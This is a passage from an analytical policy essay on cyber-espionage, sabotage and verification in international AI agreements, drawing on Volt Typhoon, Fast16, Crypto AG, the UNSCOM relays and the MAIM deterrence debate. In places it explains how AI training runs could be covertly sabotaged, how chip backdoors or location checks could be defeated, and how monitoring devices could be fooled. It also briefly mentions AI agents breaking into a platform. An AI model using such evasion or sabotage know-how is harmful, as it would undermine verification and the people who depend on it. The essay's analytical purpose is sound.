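In February 2024, American agencies made a judgment of this kind about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they say works for the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the NSA and FBI also signed, assessed that the group was positioning itself in American networks to launch disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. The agencies had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations in the United States and its territories, according to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024).

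China denies the charge. In April 2024 its Foreign Ministry said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group with no state behind it.

The choice of targets is the strongest public evidence of the group's purpose. A water utility has few secrets that would interest a foreign intelligence service, and a ransomware gang would normally demand money instead of staying quietly in the network. The evidence of intended sabotage is weaker for a telephone company, where an intruder could want to listen to customers' calls or cut them off. The evidence also shows only that the group wanted the ability to attack, and China might never use it.

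The same agencies reached a different conclusion about another Chinese campaign, which overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. According to CISA (2025), state-sponsored hackers kept persistent access to critical infrastructure networks in many countries, and the intrusions fed a global espionage system. Volt Typhoon also sought persistent access to critical infrastructure, so the length of an intrusion and whether it targets critical infrastructure are evidently not enough to distinguish espionage from preparation for sabotage.

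### Whether the defender has to assume the worst

Finally, Buchanan argues that any intrusion into an important network is threatening, because the defender cannot be sure what it is for and a mistake could have serious consequences. He accepts that policymakers may decide a rival is only preparing for a contingency rather than planning an attack. Their judgment will depend on how much they trust the rival, how important the network is and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general.

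The known cases suggest that governments can take the worst case seriously without acting as if it were certain. The American agencies concluded that China was preparing to attack water and power systems, and they advised operators to fix vulnerable equipment, strengthen their logins and keep better logs. Iran suffered actual destruction at Natanz, and according to Aanonsen's review, it responded mainly by building up its own ability to carry out cyberattacks. Healey and Robert Jervis even argue that cyber operations can sometimes relieve pressure, because they give a government an option short of military force.

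This is fairly good evidence against the idea that finding an intruder leads directly to war, but it comes from only two cases, and in both the defender had time. An electricity company can spend months cleaning its network while still supplying power, and Iran could replace its centrifuges. A government that believed an attack was days away, or that the damage would be permanent, might be much less patient.

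### What sabotage of a training run would share with Natanz

Some strategists want governments to threaten rival AI projects with sabotage. The Stuxnet attack on Natanz is one precedent, but Fast16, malicious software from 2005, is a closer one. In May 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec confirmed that Fast16 falsified computer simulations of nuclear explosions. According to Zero Day, it made the results look slightly worse than they were, so that engineers would think a working design had failed. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so repeating the calculation on one of them gave the same wrong answer.

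David Albright thinks Fast16's target was Iran, though he does not rule out North Korea or Syria. According to the Slovenian article, there is no proof that anyone ever used Fast16, but the code offers some indirect evidence that someone did. Its developers added support for versions of the simulation software out of order, which suggested to the Symantec researchers that the developers were tracking which versions particular engineers had on their computers at the time. If so, the sabotage needed a steady supply of intelligence from inside the program.

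A saboteur in an AI data center would need similar information. The job schedules and training logs that could reveal a prohibited run would also help a saboteur choose when to interfere with it. Interference would be hardest to notice if it resembled routine failures. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that extra failures did not at first look like an attack, and many training runs already stop and restart because of faulty hardware.

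The big difference is that an AI developer can go back to saved work, whereas Iran had to build new centrifuges. Engineers regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, and after a crash they restart from the latest good copy. If DeepSeek had saved V3 every hour, a crash would have lost it at most an hour of work on 2,048 chips, worth about $4,100 at the $2 per chip-hour it assumed. The chips would have been undamaged, and training could have resumed as soon as the engineers fixed the fault.

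Quiet tampering would do more harm, because copies saved after it began might also be spoiled. If DeepSeek had discovered that someone had been altering V3 for three weeks, it would have had to repeat about a million chip-hours of training, 37% of the total, costing about $2 million. Unless the attackers got back in, the delay would still have been three weeks, rather than the years some people claimed for Stuxnet.

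AI engineers could also check their results more easily than Fast16's targets could. Iran was not going to set off a nuclear bomb to check a simulation, but an AI developer can test a half-trained model at any time and repeat part of the calculation on computers outside the suspect network. A modest loss of quality could still be mistaken for a disappointing experiment, because nobody knows exactly how good a new model should be, whereas centrifuges have a known correct speed. Albright doubts that Fast16's false results would have ended up in real weapons, but an AI developer that did not notice the tampering might well release the model, exposing everyone, including the saboteur, to faults that nobody had planned.

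After Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment, according to Zero Day. An intruder who only wanted to verify an AI agreement could have the same effect if discovered, even without altering anything. The developer would have to check whether the intruder had tampered with the training text, the software or the weights. If its engineers could not rule out tampering, the cautious course would be to return to a copy of the model saved before the intruder arrived, but no such copy would exist if the intruder had been there since the first day of training.

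## Covert devices in exported equipment and inspection systems

The attackers at Natanz had to get into equipment that Iran had already installed. An intelligence service can avoid much of that work by getting to the equipment before the target receives it. It can then add an implant, hidden hardware or software that reports on the equipment or lets an outsider control it. Chinese AI developers still use many American chips, so the United States could in principle learn from the chips where they are and how heavily they are used. American intelligence has obtained this kind of access before, once through an arms inspection system.

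### Crypto AG

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The fullest account is the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, which reprints a Washington Post investigation based on the two agencies' internal histories. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, confirms that foreign intelligence services owned the company and that it exported machines with weak codes.

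An electronic cipher machine typically combines a message with a long stream of characters that should look random. The NSA designed some machines so that this stream repeated soon enough for NSA computers to find the pattern, while friendly governments got secure versions. The weakness sometimes cut the time needed to break a code from months to seconds, although the NSA still had to intercept the messages.

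At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. American analysts could read 80–90% of Iran's messages. But the Soviet Union and China suspected the company's ties to the West and never bought from it. Washington learned about the two countries only indirectly, by reading what other governments wrote about their dealings with them. A verifier of AI agreements would probably have the same trouble, because the governments most worth checking are also the most careful about foreign equipment.

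Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The first machine with insides designed entirely by the NSA appeared in 1967, and the CIA and West German intelligence bought the company in 1970. The Germans agreed to sell their share in September 1993, though Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The CIA kept the company until 2018.

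The company's secret owners had to deceive most of its staff. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer who had apparently repaired Syria's machines on his own initiative, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another engineer designed a code that was too strong. The company discovered this too late to keep the code out of 50 machines, so it sold those to banks. The agencies wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that the company could blame on human error. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War, but a mathematician working secretly for the agencies told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked a different, outdated device, and they kept buying the company's machines.

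President Reagan helped expose the operation in 1986, when he justified the bombing of Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and grew more worried about its own. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the weak codes. He spent nine months in prison and then took his suspicions to the press. At least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

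The full story came out only in 2020, and foreign governments hardly reacted. Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* suggests that complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. The affair did more damage to Switzerland's reputation for neutrality, which had helped to sell the machines. Swiss intelligence had known about the ownership since 1993 and used the weak codes for its own spying, without telling the responsible ministers.

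The inquiry concluded that the Swiss government should not buy encryption equipment from foreign suppliers, because it can inspect or influence a design only if the supplier works in Switzerland. That is sensible, but domestic suppliers can also sell insecure equipment. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure machines to Swiss federal agencies, and the Defense Department discovered the problem and had to fix it.

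### Network equipment in transit

An intelligence service can also tamper with equipment without the manufacturer's help. An internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers (the devices that direct network traffic) being shipped to foreign customers. Its staff took the packages to a secret location, installed implants called beacons, which later connect to the NSA over the internet, then resealed the boxes and sent them on. Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) quotes one case in which a beacon took several months to connect, after which the NSA could explore the customer's network.

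Der Spiegel first reported the practice in December 2013, according to *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (2014). The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter in a book in May 2014, with a photograph that Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) says shows an NSA team working on a Cisco router. The newsletter shows that the NSA was intercepting equipment by 2010, but not when it began or whether it stopped.

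Cisco's chief executive complained to President Barack Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to decoy addresses, which helps only if the interceptors don't know which addresses are decoys. Cisco also said that it did not work with any government to weaken its products, TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers* reported. Even if true, that statement would be of little comfort to customers, because Cisco could not vouch for what happened to equipment after it left the factory.

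### The UN cameras in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Its monitoring system, which included video cameras, eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove to the sites to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

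Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas in some of the relays to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have trouble picking up these links because they use narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, but a well-placed relay can do so easily. The messages were valuable to American military planners and had little to do with banned weapons. The espionage lasted about three years and ended before UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998.

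UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation. Inspectors had brought in commercial scanners to record coded radio messages from Saddam Hussein's security forces, who were also hiding evidence of weapons. Washington gave UNSCOM the parts of the messages that concerned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The Clinton administration confirmed this operation in January 1999 but would not comment directly on the hidden antennas.

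American officials had considered the risk of discrediting the inspections but wrongly judged discovery unlikely. UNSCOM's own technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters. British intelligence intercepted his report and in May 1997 asked the NSA for an explanation, but did not get one.

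The report about the antennas relied on documents and unnamed sources. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM when it installed the relays, did not believe it. He pointed out that the stations stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart. If Gellman's sources were right, those technicians missed the antennas despite having the best opportunity to find them.

The scandal made it harder to restart the inspections, which Iraq had already stopped in 1998. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished and that a UN review panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. The commission that replaced UNSCOM recruited its own inspectors. It accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return.

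### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator mentioned calls in Washington for exported chips to report their location. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor (a hidden way to enter or control a chip), and Nvidia said its chips had none.

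Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and the Chinese government wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. The older cases also show why a manufacturer's denial cannot settle such a question. Crypto's chief executive went on Swiss television in 1994 and denied charges he knew to be true. Cisco may have told the truth without knowing what was in its customers' routers.

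Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers with advanced chips, to catch smugglers diverting them to China. Most of the trackers were apparently in the packaging, but a source described one shipment with trackers inside the servers themselves. The report did not contradict Nvidia's denial, because the trackers were not a feature of its chips, but it showed that a customer who believed Nvidia could still receive a server with a US tracker in it.

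A tracker can show investigators where a box went but not what anyone later computed on the chips. It also stops working when its battery runs out or a smuggler finds it. Reuters' sources in the Chinese trade said they routinely looked for trackers. A buyer who finds a strange radio device in a server cannot easily tell that it reports only a location, and might reasonably search every other server for something worse.

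Some American lawmakers want chips to report their location openly. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on exported AI chips. Under the bill, officials would also study further measures, including ways to verify what a chip is being used for and to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. This public text was enough to give China's regulator reason to worry that a location check might lead to more intrusive controls.

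The export rule that took effect in November 2026 works mainly through licenses and customer records, which smugglers can falsify. In December 2026 Jensen Huang admitted to senators that smugglers were moving servers with Nvidia's chips, which strengthens the case for some physical check. Nvidia prefers an optional check. In December 2025 it described monitoring software that customers could choose to install. Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location, and Nvidia said it could not switch a chip off. Honest customers might find the software useful for managing their data centers, but smugglers would not install it.

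China's purchasing policy suggests that security was only part of its concern. In August 2025, according to Reuters, Chinese officials asked companies why they were buying H20s when they could buy domestic chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep out the faster H200, and then that Beijing had approved a first batch. If Beijing had been convinced that Nvidia's chips contained a backdoor, it would probably not have allowed a large shipment, unless it could confine the chips to less sensitive work. Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies by May 2026, but because Beijing also controls imports, that figure is not a reliable estimate of how many arrived.

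### How a location check works

The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, it would have to be within 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

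Someone cheating can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. A better attack is to extract the chip's key, keep it on a computer in Singapore and send the chip to China. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, in storage or stolen.

The method works better for export controls than for an AI agreement. A one-millisecond delay could mean a distance of up to 100 km, so a server cannot distinguish a declared data center from a secret one across the city unless the server is very close by. The check also cannot identify the customer, who may be renting the chip from another country.

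Other functions would give an outsider much more:

| Function | What an outsider could learn or do | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Confirm that a particular chip is within a certain distance | Who is using the chip, and for what |
| Usage report | See how hard the chips are working and for how long, and so estimate the size of a training run | What model they are training and how capable it will be |
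| Remote shutdown | Stop the chips, including in the middle of a lawful training run | What the chips were doing |

The usage report is the most valuable for verification because it would show how heavily the equipment is used and for how long, which an outsider otherwise has to guess. A rival could also use it to follow a developer's progress. A remote shutdown adds nothing to verification, but whoever controls it could use it for sabotage, and it would work far faster than Stuxnet did.

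### Why a buyer cannot be sure

A cautious buyer could let the chips send only very short messages. Suppose each of the 2,048 chips in a cluster like DeepSeek's may send one kilobyte an hour, which is more than enough for a location reply. If all of them secretly sent pieces of the weights of DeepSeek's V3 model, copying the whole model would take about 37 years. The limit would protect the model, but a usage report needs only a few bytes and would still fit, and the buyer could not see it if the chip encrypted its replies.

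If the chip's replies used an open format and a type of digital signature that has only one valid value for each number signed, the buyer could check that each reply contained only the signature. The chip could still reveal a little information through the timing of its replies.

A shutdown command is harder to rule out because it travels toward the chip. Every location check begins with a number sent to the chip, and a designer could make the chip stop when it receives one particular number. If the number is 128 bits long, a buyer testing a billion values a second could not try them all within the age of the universe. The two sides could reduce this danger by generating each number jointly, so that neither could choose it. But the designer could use a different trigger, such as a date or a rare pattern in the training data.

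Disconnecting the chips from the internet would block remote commands, but it would also block the location check. It would not protect against chips that need a new permission code regularly to keep working.

The buyer cannot easily settle the matter by opening a chip, either. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and taking the chip apart destroys it. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved research problems, including how to check whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its published design. Even a perfect match would not rule out later changes to the chip's built-in software. Examiners might also find a weakness but be unable to prove it was deliberate, which is what Crypto's owners counted on.

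Testing samples is a particularly weak defense against tampering in transit. If an intelligence service altered 1% of a large shipment and the buyer took apart 50 chips at random, the buyer would have about a 60% chance of missing every altered chip. To reduce that chance to 5%, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips, worth about $9 million at $30,000 each.

### The case for declared devices

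The alternative is to monitor the chips with separate devices that both sides know about and can examine, such as the network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose. The two states would vet the designs together, and they could attach some versions to chips already in use. Relying on security features inside the chips, by contrast, might mean replacing insecure chips and would require trusting the supplier.

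A power meter also reveals much less than the chip it monitors. The host knows what the meter measures and can check the readings against its own meter. Because the device is not secret, the verifying state can show the readings to other governments without losing a source, which the United States could not do with its intercepts from Libya.

Random selection would discourage tampering. Suppose the verifier brings 20 identical devices, and the host randomly picks 10 to take apart and installs the rest. If the verifier had altered five of them, the chance that the host would take none of the five apart is only 1.6%. But if the verifier had altered just one, that device would have a 50% chance of being installed.

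UNSCOM's relays are the most awkward precedent for this proposal. Iraq had agreed to the relays, and its technicians could open them but apparently did not find the antennas. An AI agreement could do better by providing a jointly approved design to compare the equipment with and spare units to take apart at leisure, neither of which the Iraqis had. It could also have an international body employ the people who install and repair the devices. In Iraq, the US government lent UNSCOM some of the technicians who were secretly working for American intelligence.

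Inspection also creates a risk for the verifier, because engineers who understand a device well enough to trust it may learn how to fool it. For example, they could keep a power meter's readings steady by running pointless calculations whenever the chips are not doing prohibited work. Network taps would be harder to fool in this way, but the data they collect may include the model itself. The taps would have to analyze that data on site and send out only a result, so each side would need to trust the computer doing the analysis.

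Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If a shutdown needed both countries' consent, neither could use it alone to sabotage the other, but a violator could veto the shutdown of its own chips. Leaving out the shutdown function would probably be better, because a device that cannot stop a chip is easier for the host to accept and examine.

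Declared devices can monitor only the chips they are attached to. Governments would still need their intelligence services to find a hidden data center, and those services would be tempted to use the devices as cover, as American intelligence did with the cameras in Iraq.

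## When spying on an AI program looks like preparation for an attack

American intelligence hid its eavesdropping in Iraq because discovery would discredit the inspections. Some strategists instead want each government to know that its AI rivals are watching its most powerful projects and can damage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

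Under MAIM, a government spies on a rival's AI project to judge whether the project is dangerous, and the same information helps the government plan an attack. A rival that discovers the spying can't easily tell whether it is meant to assess the project or prepare an attack.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one country had it, that country might develop weapons nobody could resist, perhaps including a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. A country that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect would make other governments want to stop a country from building it.

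They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

They think rivals could see such a project coming, because it needs enormous data centers and because one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Rivals could also sabotage it by using insiders, quietly spoiling a training run or, as a last resort, firing missiles. Building the data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A government that understood all this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it would have little reason to race.

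The conclusion depends heavily on intelligence. Sabotage requires knowing what to attack, and the threat of sabotage deters only a government that expects others to notice what it is doing. Nuclear deterrence depends less on intelligence services, because a missile attack is obvious.

### Espionage on the ladder of escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which hostile acts are more serious than others, so that nobody mistakes a small one for the start of a war. The table follows their example of such a ranking, and the last column adds what an attacker would probably need to know.

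| Step, from least to most serious | Examples | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages, entering employees' devices | Who works on the project |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Training schedules, and how engineers look for faults |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centers or power plants | How the power and cooling controls work |
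| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants | Which buildings house the project |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI | The rival's wider forces and infrastructure |

Espionage is the mildest step, but it supplies most of the last column. It can also prevent an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody sabotages a data center that only runs a chatbot. A stolen job schedule would be useful to a saboteur, but it could also show that a suspicious cluster was just answering customers' questions. However, the paper's advice to collect information on developers' projects and scientists appears under a heading about expanding the arsenal of cyberattacks.

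On this scale, stealing a model's weights ranks with covert sabotage, above ordinary espionage. So a government that stole an unreleased model's weights only to test the model would already have gone beyond spying.

MAIM would worsen Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma, in which a defender who finds an intruder cannot tell whether it is there to observe or to attack. Even if the intruder is only observing, the government that finds it has reason to fear damage, because its rival has announced that it will follow spying with sabotage.

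### Arnold's doubts about observation

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, finds the framework compelling but doubts that governments can see enough to use it safely. Chips and data centers may be poor indicators of AI progress because new algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. He imagines a case in which American officials notice China stockpiling chips and respond with sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

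Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train models and their benchmark scores. That supports watching chips to see who is in the race, though doing so helps much less in judging which of two similarly equipped developers is about to make a breakthrough.

Arnold also fears that a breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to detect it and respond. David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections give months to years. Even if that is right, a foreign government can respond only after it notices the recursion. If it noticed a six-month recursion after four months, it would have two months to confirm the finding, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage. The attackers at Natanz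 began preparing about two years before their software reportedly got in. To act within two months, a government would probably have to break into its rivals' networks in advance.

The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of leading models, some with several sites, and thinks Chinese developers would be harder to infiltrate because the state can watch people closely. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings. Their point applies more to sabotage than to observation, because an attacker can disable a data center without knowing which team designed the model inside, but an observer can't judge whether the model is dangerous without learning a good deal about the team's work.

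Finally, Arnold warns that espionage can itself cause a crisis, and that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They also say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence. Both points are fair, since the agencies would keep spying even without MAIM. But MAIM's advice that states develop more ways to sabotage AI projects, and not harden their own, goes beyond describing what governments already do.

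### Red lines and the cost of ignoring them

AI improves in small steps, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China should decide that the United States has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion, in which AIs build the next generation of AI, as a red line. They say sabotage would clearly be justified once a huge fleet of AIs was doing this with full autonomy.

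Developers may approach full autonomy in AI research without an obvious moment when they cross the line. Anthropic estimated that its models led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, but that doesn't settle whether a rival should act at 60%, at 90% or only at 100%. A spy could steal Anthropic's figure but would still have to trust its method of rating its own models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* includes a checklist for deterrence, which requires a red line that others can monitor and that a rival cannot avoid crossing if it takes the unwanted action. Full autonomy is hard to monitor from outside, and a company could stay short of it by keeping a few people nominally in charge.

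Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without saying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But American agencies say Volt Typhoon entered energy and water companies' networks to prepare for such attacks. The vague threat may have deterred an attack, but it evidently did not prevent intrusions that could lead to one.

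Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would carry out their threats. If the United States might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China's leaders could prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A related objection is that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even anonymous sabotage can deter, because a developer that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it.

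Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a more basic objection in a critique for the research organization RAND. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a country that halts its program ends up about as badly off as if a rival had destroyed it, since it loses the program either way. Suppose a project costs 100, success is worth 1,000, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it. Its expected value is still 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100, so racing looks better than giving up. At those odds, sabotage alone deters a government only if success is worth less than five times the project's cost.

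Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection and would face increasingly severe responses, which would make racing less attractive. Threats aimed specifically at recursive AI development might also push the racer toward less risky methods. This seems a reasonable argument for some deterrent effect, but it relies on steps beyond quiet sabotage, where a mistake would do more harm.

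### How often an alarm would be false

The RAND critics also warned about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly making a dangerous breakthrough. An intelligence service would notice a real breakthrough 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. In 1,000 such situations, the expected results would be:

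| | Breakthrough | No breakthrough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are true. The service is fairly good by ordinary standards, but real breakthroughs are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones.

Catching every breakthrough would raise the share of true alarms only from 30% to about 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 81%. More collection may therefore help less than better checks on what the service already has. If a second, independent source of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance of a real breakthrough would rise from 30% to 77%. But sources that look independent may not be. Powell's claim about germ trucks in Iraq, for example, supposedly had four independent sources.

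False alarms also accumulate. If errors were independent, a service that made a new assessment every three months would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no breakthrough, and 88% over five such years.

If sabotage would reliably stop a real breakthrough, acting at 30% makes sense for a government that thinks ignoring a true alarm would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking by mistake (95 ÷ 40). Leaders who believed that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence could easily think the difference was that large. They could even attack at a much lower probability, so the higher they thought the stakes were, the weaker the evidence they would need.

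*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which Americans considered how their government should respond to the arrival of human-level AI. Participants favored more aggressive responses if they thought that whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. Those responses would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, which are slow partly because they give other officials a chance to question the evidence.

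False alarms would also weaken deterrence. If every alarm led to sabotage, a developer that kept within the limits would still have a 10% chance of being sabotaged, and one that broke them would have an 80% chance, so breaking the limits would add only 70 percentage points to the risk.

### Keeping thieves out and letting rivals see in

MAIM depends on rivals being able to spy on each other's AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most developers is lax enough for a well-resourced country to do so. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and small hostile states. Developers would therefore have to stop most thieves while still leaving their projects open to a major power's spies.

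That is possible in principle, because major intelligence services have more skilled people, more money and more patience than other attackers. But a network that Chinese intelligence can break into is also open to an equally capable service from another country. The gap between strong and weak attackers can also change. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform, and similar tools could give a small group some of the abilities of a large service.

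A developer could protect a model's weights much better than evidence of a training run by limiting how much data an intruder can send out. DeepSeek's V3 model takes up about 670 gigabytes, while evidence of a training run, such as a job schedule, might take up one megabyte. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, an intruder would need almost two years to copy V3 but less than two minutes to copy the schedule.

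It would not protect the developer's methods, since a better algorithm can be described as briefly as a job schedule. It would also do nothing against sabotage, because a harmful command is even shorter.

American developers are unlikely to leave their networks open on purpose. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that many of these companies are young, have little experience of sophisticated espionage and depend on giving very large numbers of people access to their technology. They already have trouble keeping intruders out, and any weakness they left for verification would also benefit their commercial rivals. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite of the MAIM strategy. The United States would harden its projects and deliberately make their progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but it is closer to what a company protecting its secrets would do anyway.

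### Planning to watch, intervene and steal

A recent set of American recommendations shows how easily the purposes of spying mix. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what would happen if the United States or China came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It advises the US government to:

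- track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems,
- run an exercise on when, and by what means, it might halt a Chinese AGI project, and
- prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

A single break-in could yield test results that show how good a Chinese model is, a training schedule that would help officials plan an intervention, and weights worth stealing. China would have little reason to believe that the intruder wanted only the test results, even if that were true.

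Running an exercise is different from planning an attack, and officials might learn from it how many ways an intervention could go wrong. CNAS also thinks AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, a more cautious view than the one behind MAIM. Governments that shared this view would have less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

A country that has fallen behind may be able to restore the balance by stealing a model, without damaging anything, but the leading country would lose an expensive advantage to a rival. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that theft could keep China competitive with the United States. CNAS recommends that the United States steal such technology, while also advising it to make sure that its own technology does not aid China's AI development.

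### Vaynman's argument applied to hacking

Vaynman argues that using satellites to check an agreement does no additional harm to the target. The same may seem true of using hackers who are already in a developer's network.

The comparison with satellites fails because the target has much more control over what hackers can see. A country cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead, but it can fix weaknesses in its networks, and normally would as soon as it learned of them. If an agreement works only while each side can break into the other's networks, each side has to leave weaknesses that it could have fixed. This brings back the trade-off between transparency and security that unilateral monitoring was supposed to avoid.

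Arms control treaties required a smaller concession when they banned deliberate concealment, because a satellite can observe a missile silo but cannot change the missile's guidance system.

Access to a network is also easier to lose than a satellite's view of a base. After a government accuses the other side of cheating, its satellites can still photograph the same base, but if the accusation relied on stolen files, the target may search its network and remove the intruder. Vaynman's argument therefore covers hacking only if the agreement says nothing about network security and neither government changes its defenses because of the agreement. Governments may well spy under those conditions, but neither could count on still having access when it was most worried.

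### Limits on targets

Governments could agree to keep their spies out of the systems that control training runs, power and cooling. Breaking in elsewhere to read test reports would still be unwelcome, but it wouldn't violate the agreement.

The September 2015 US-China agreement on economic espionage, which Lohn cites, is a partial precedent. The two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through computer networks to help their own companies, but not to stop spying for national security. That limit is hard to apply to an AI model, which can be both a commercial product and a military asset. It also depends on the thief's purpose, which is often harder for a defender to establish than which machines the thief entered.

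A limit on targets would be hard to enforce, because each side would learn of a violation only if it caught the intruder, and a spy could use a permitted machine to reach a prohibited one. It would also conflict with MAIM, which depends on governments preparing sabotage in advance. A government has to decide whether it cares more about making its threat of sabotage credible or about being believed when it says it is only verifying, because those preparations make that claim hard to believe.

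### Asking before acting

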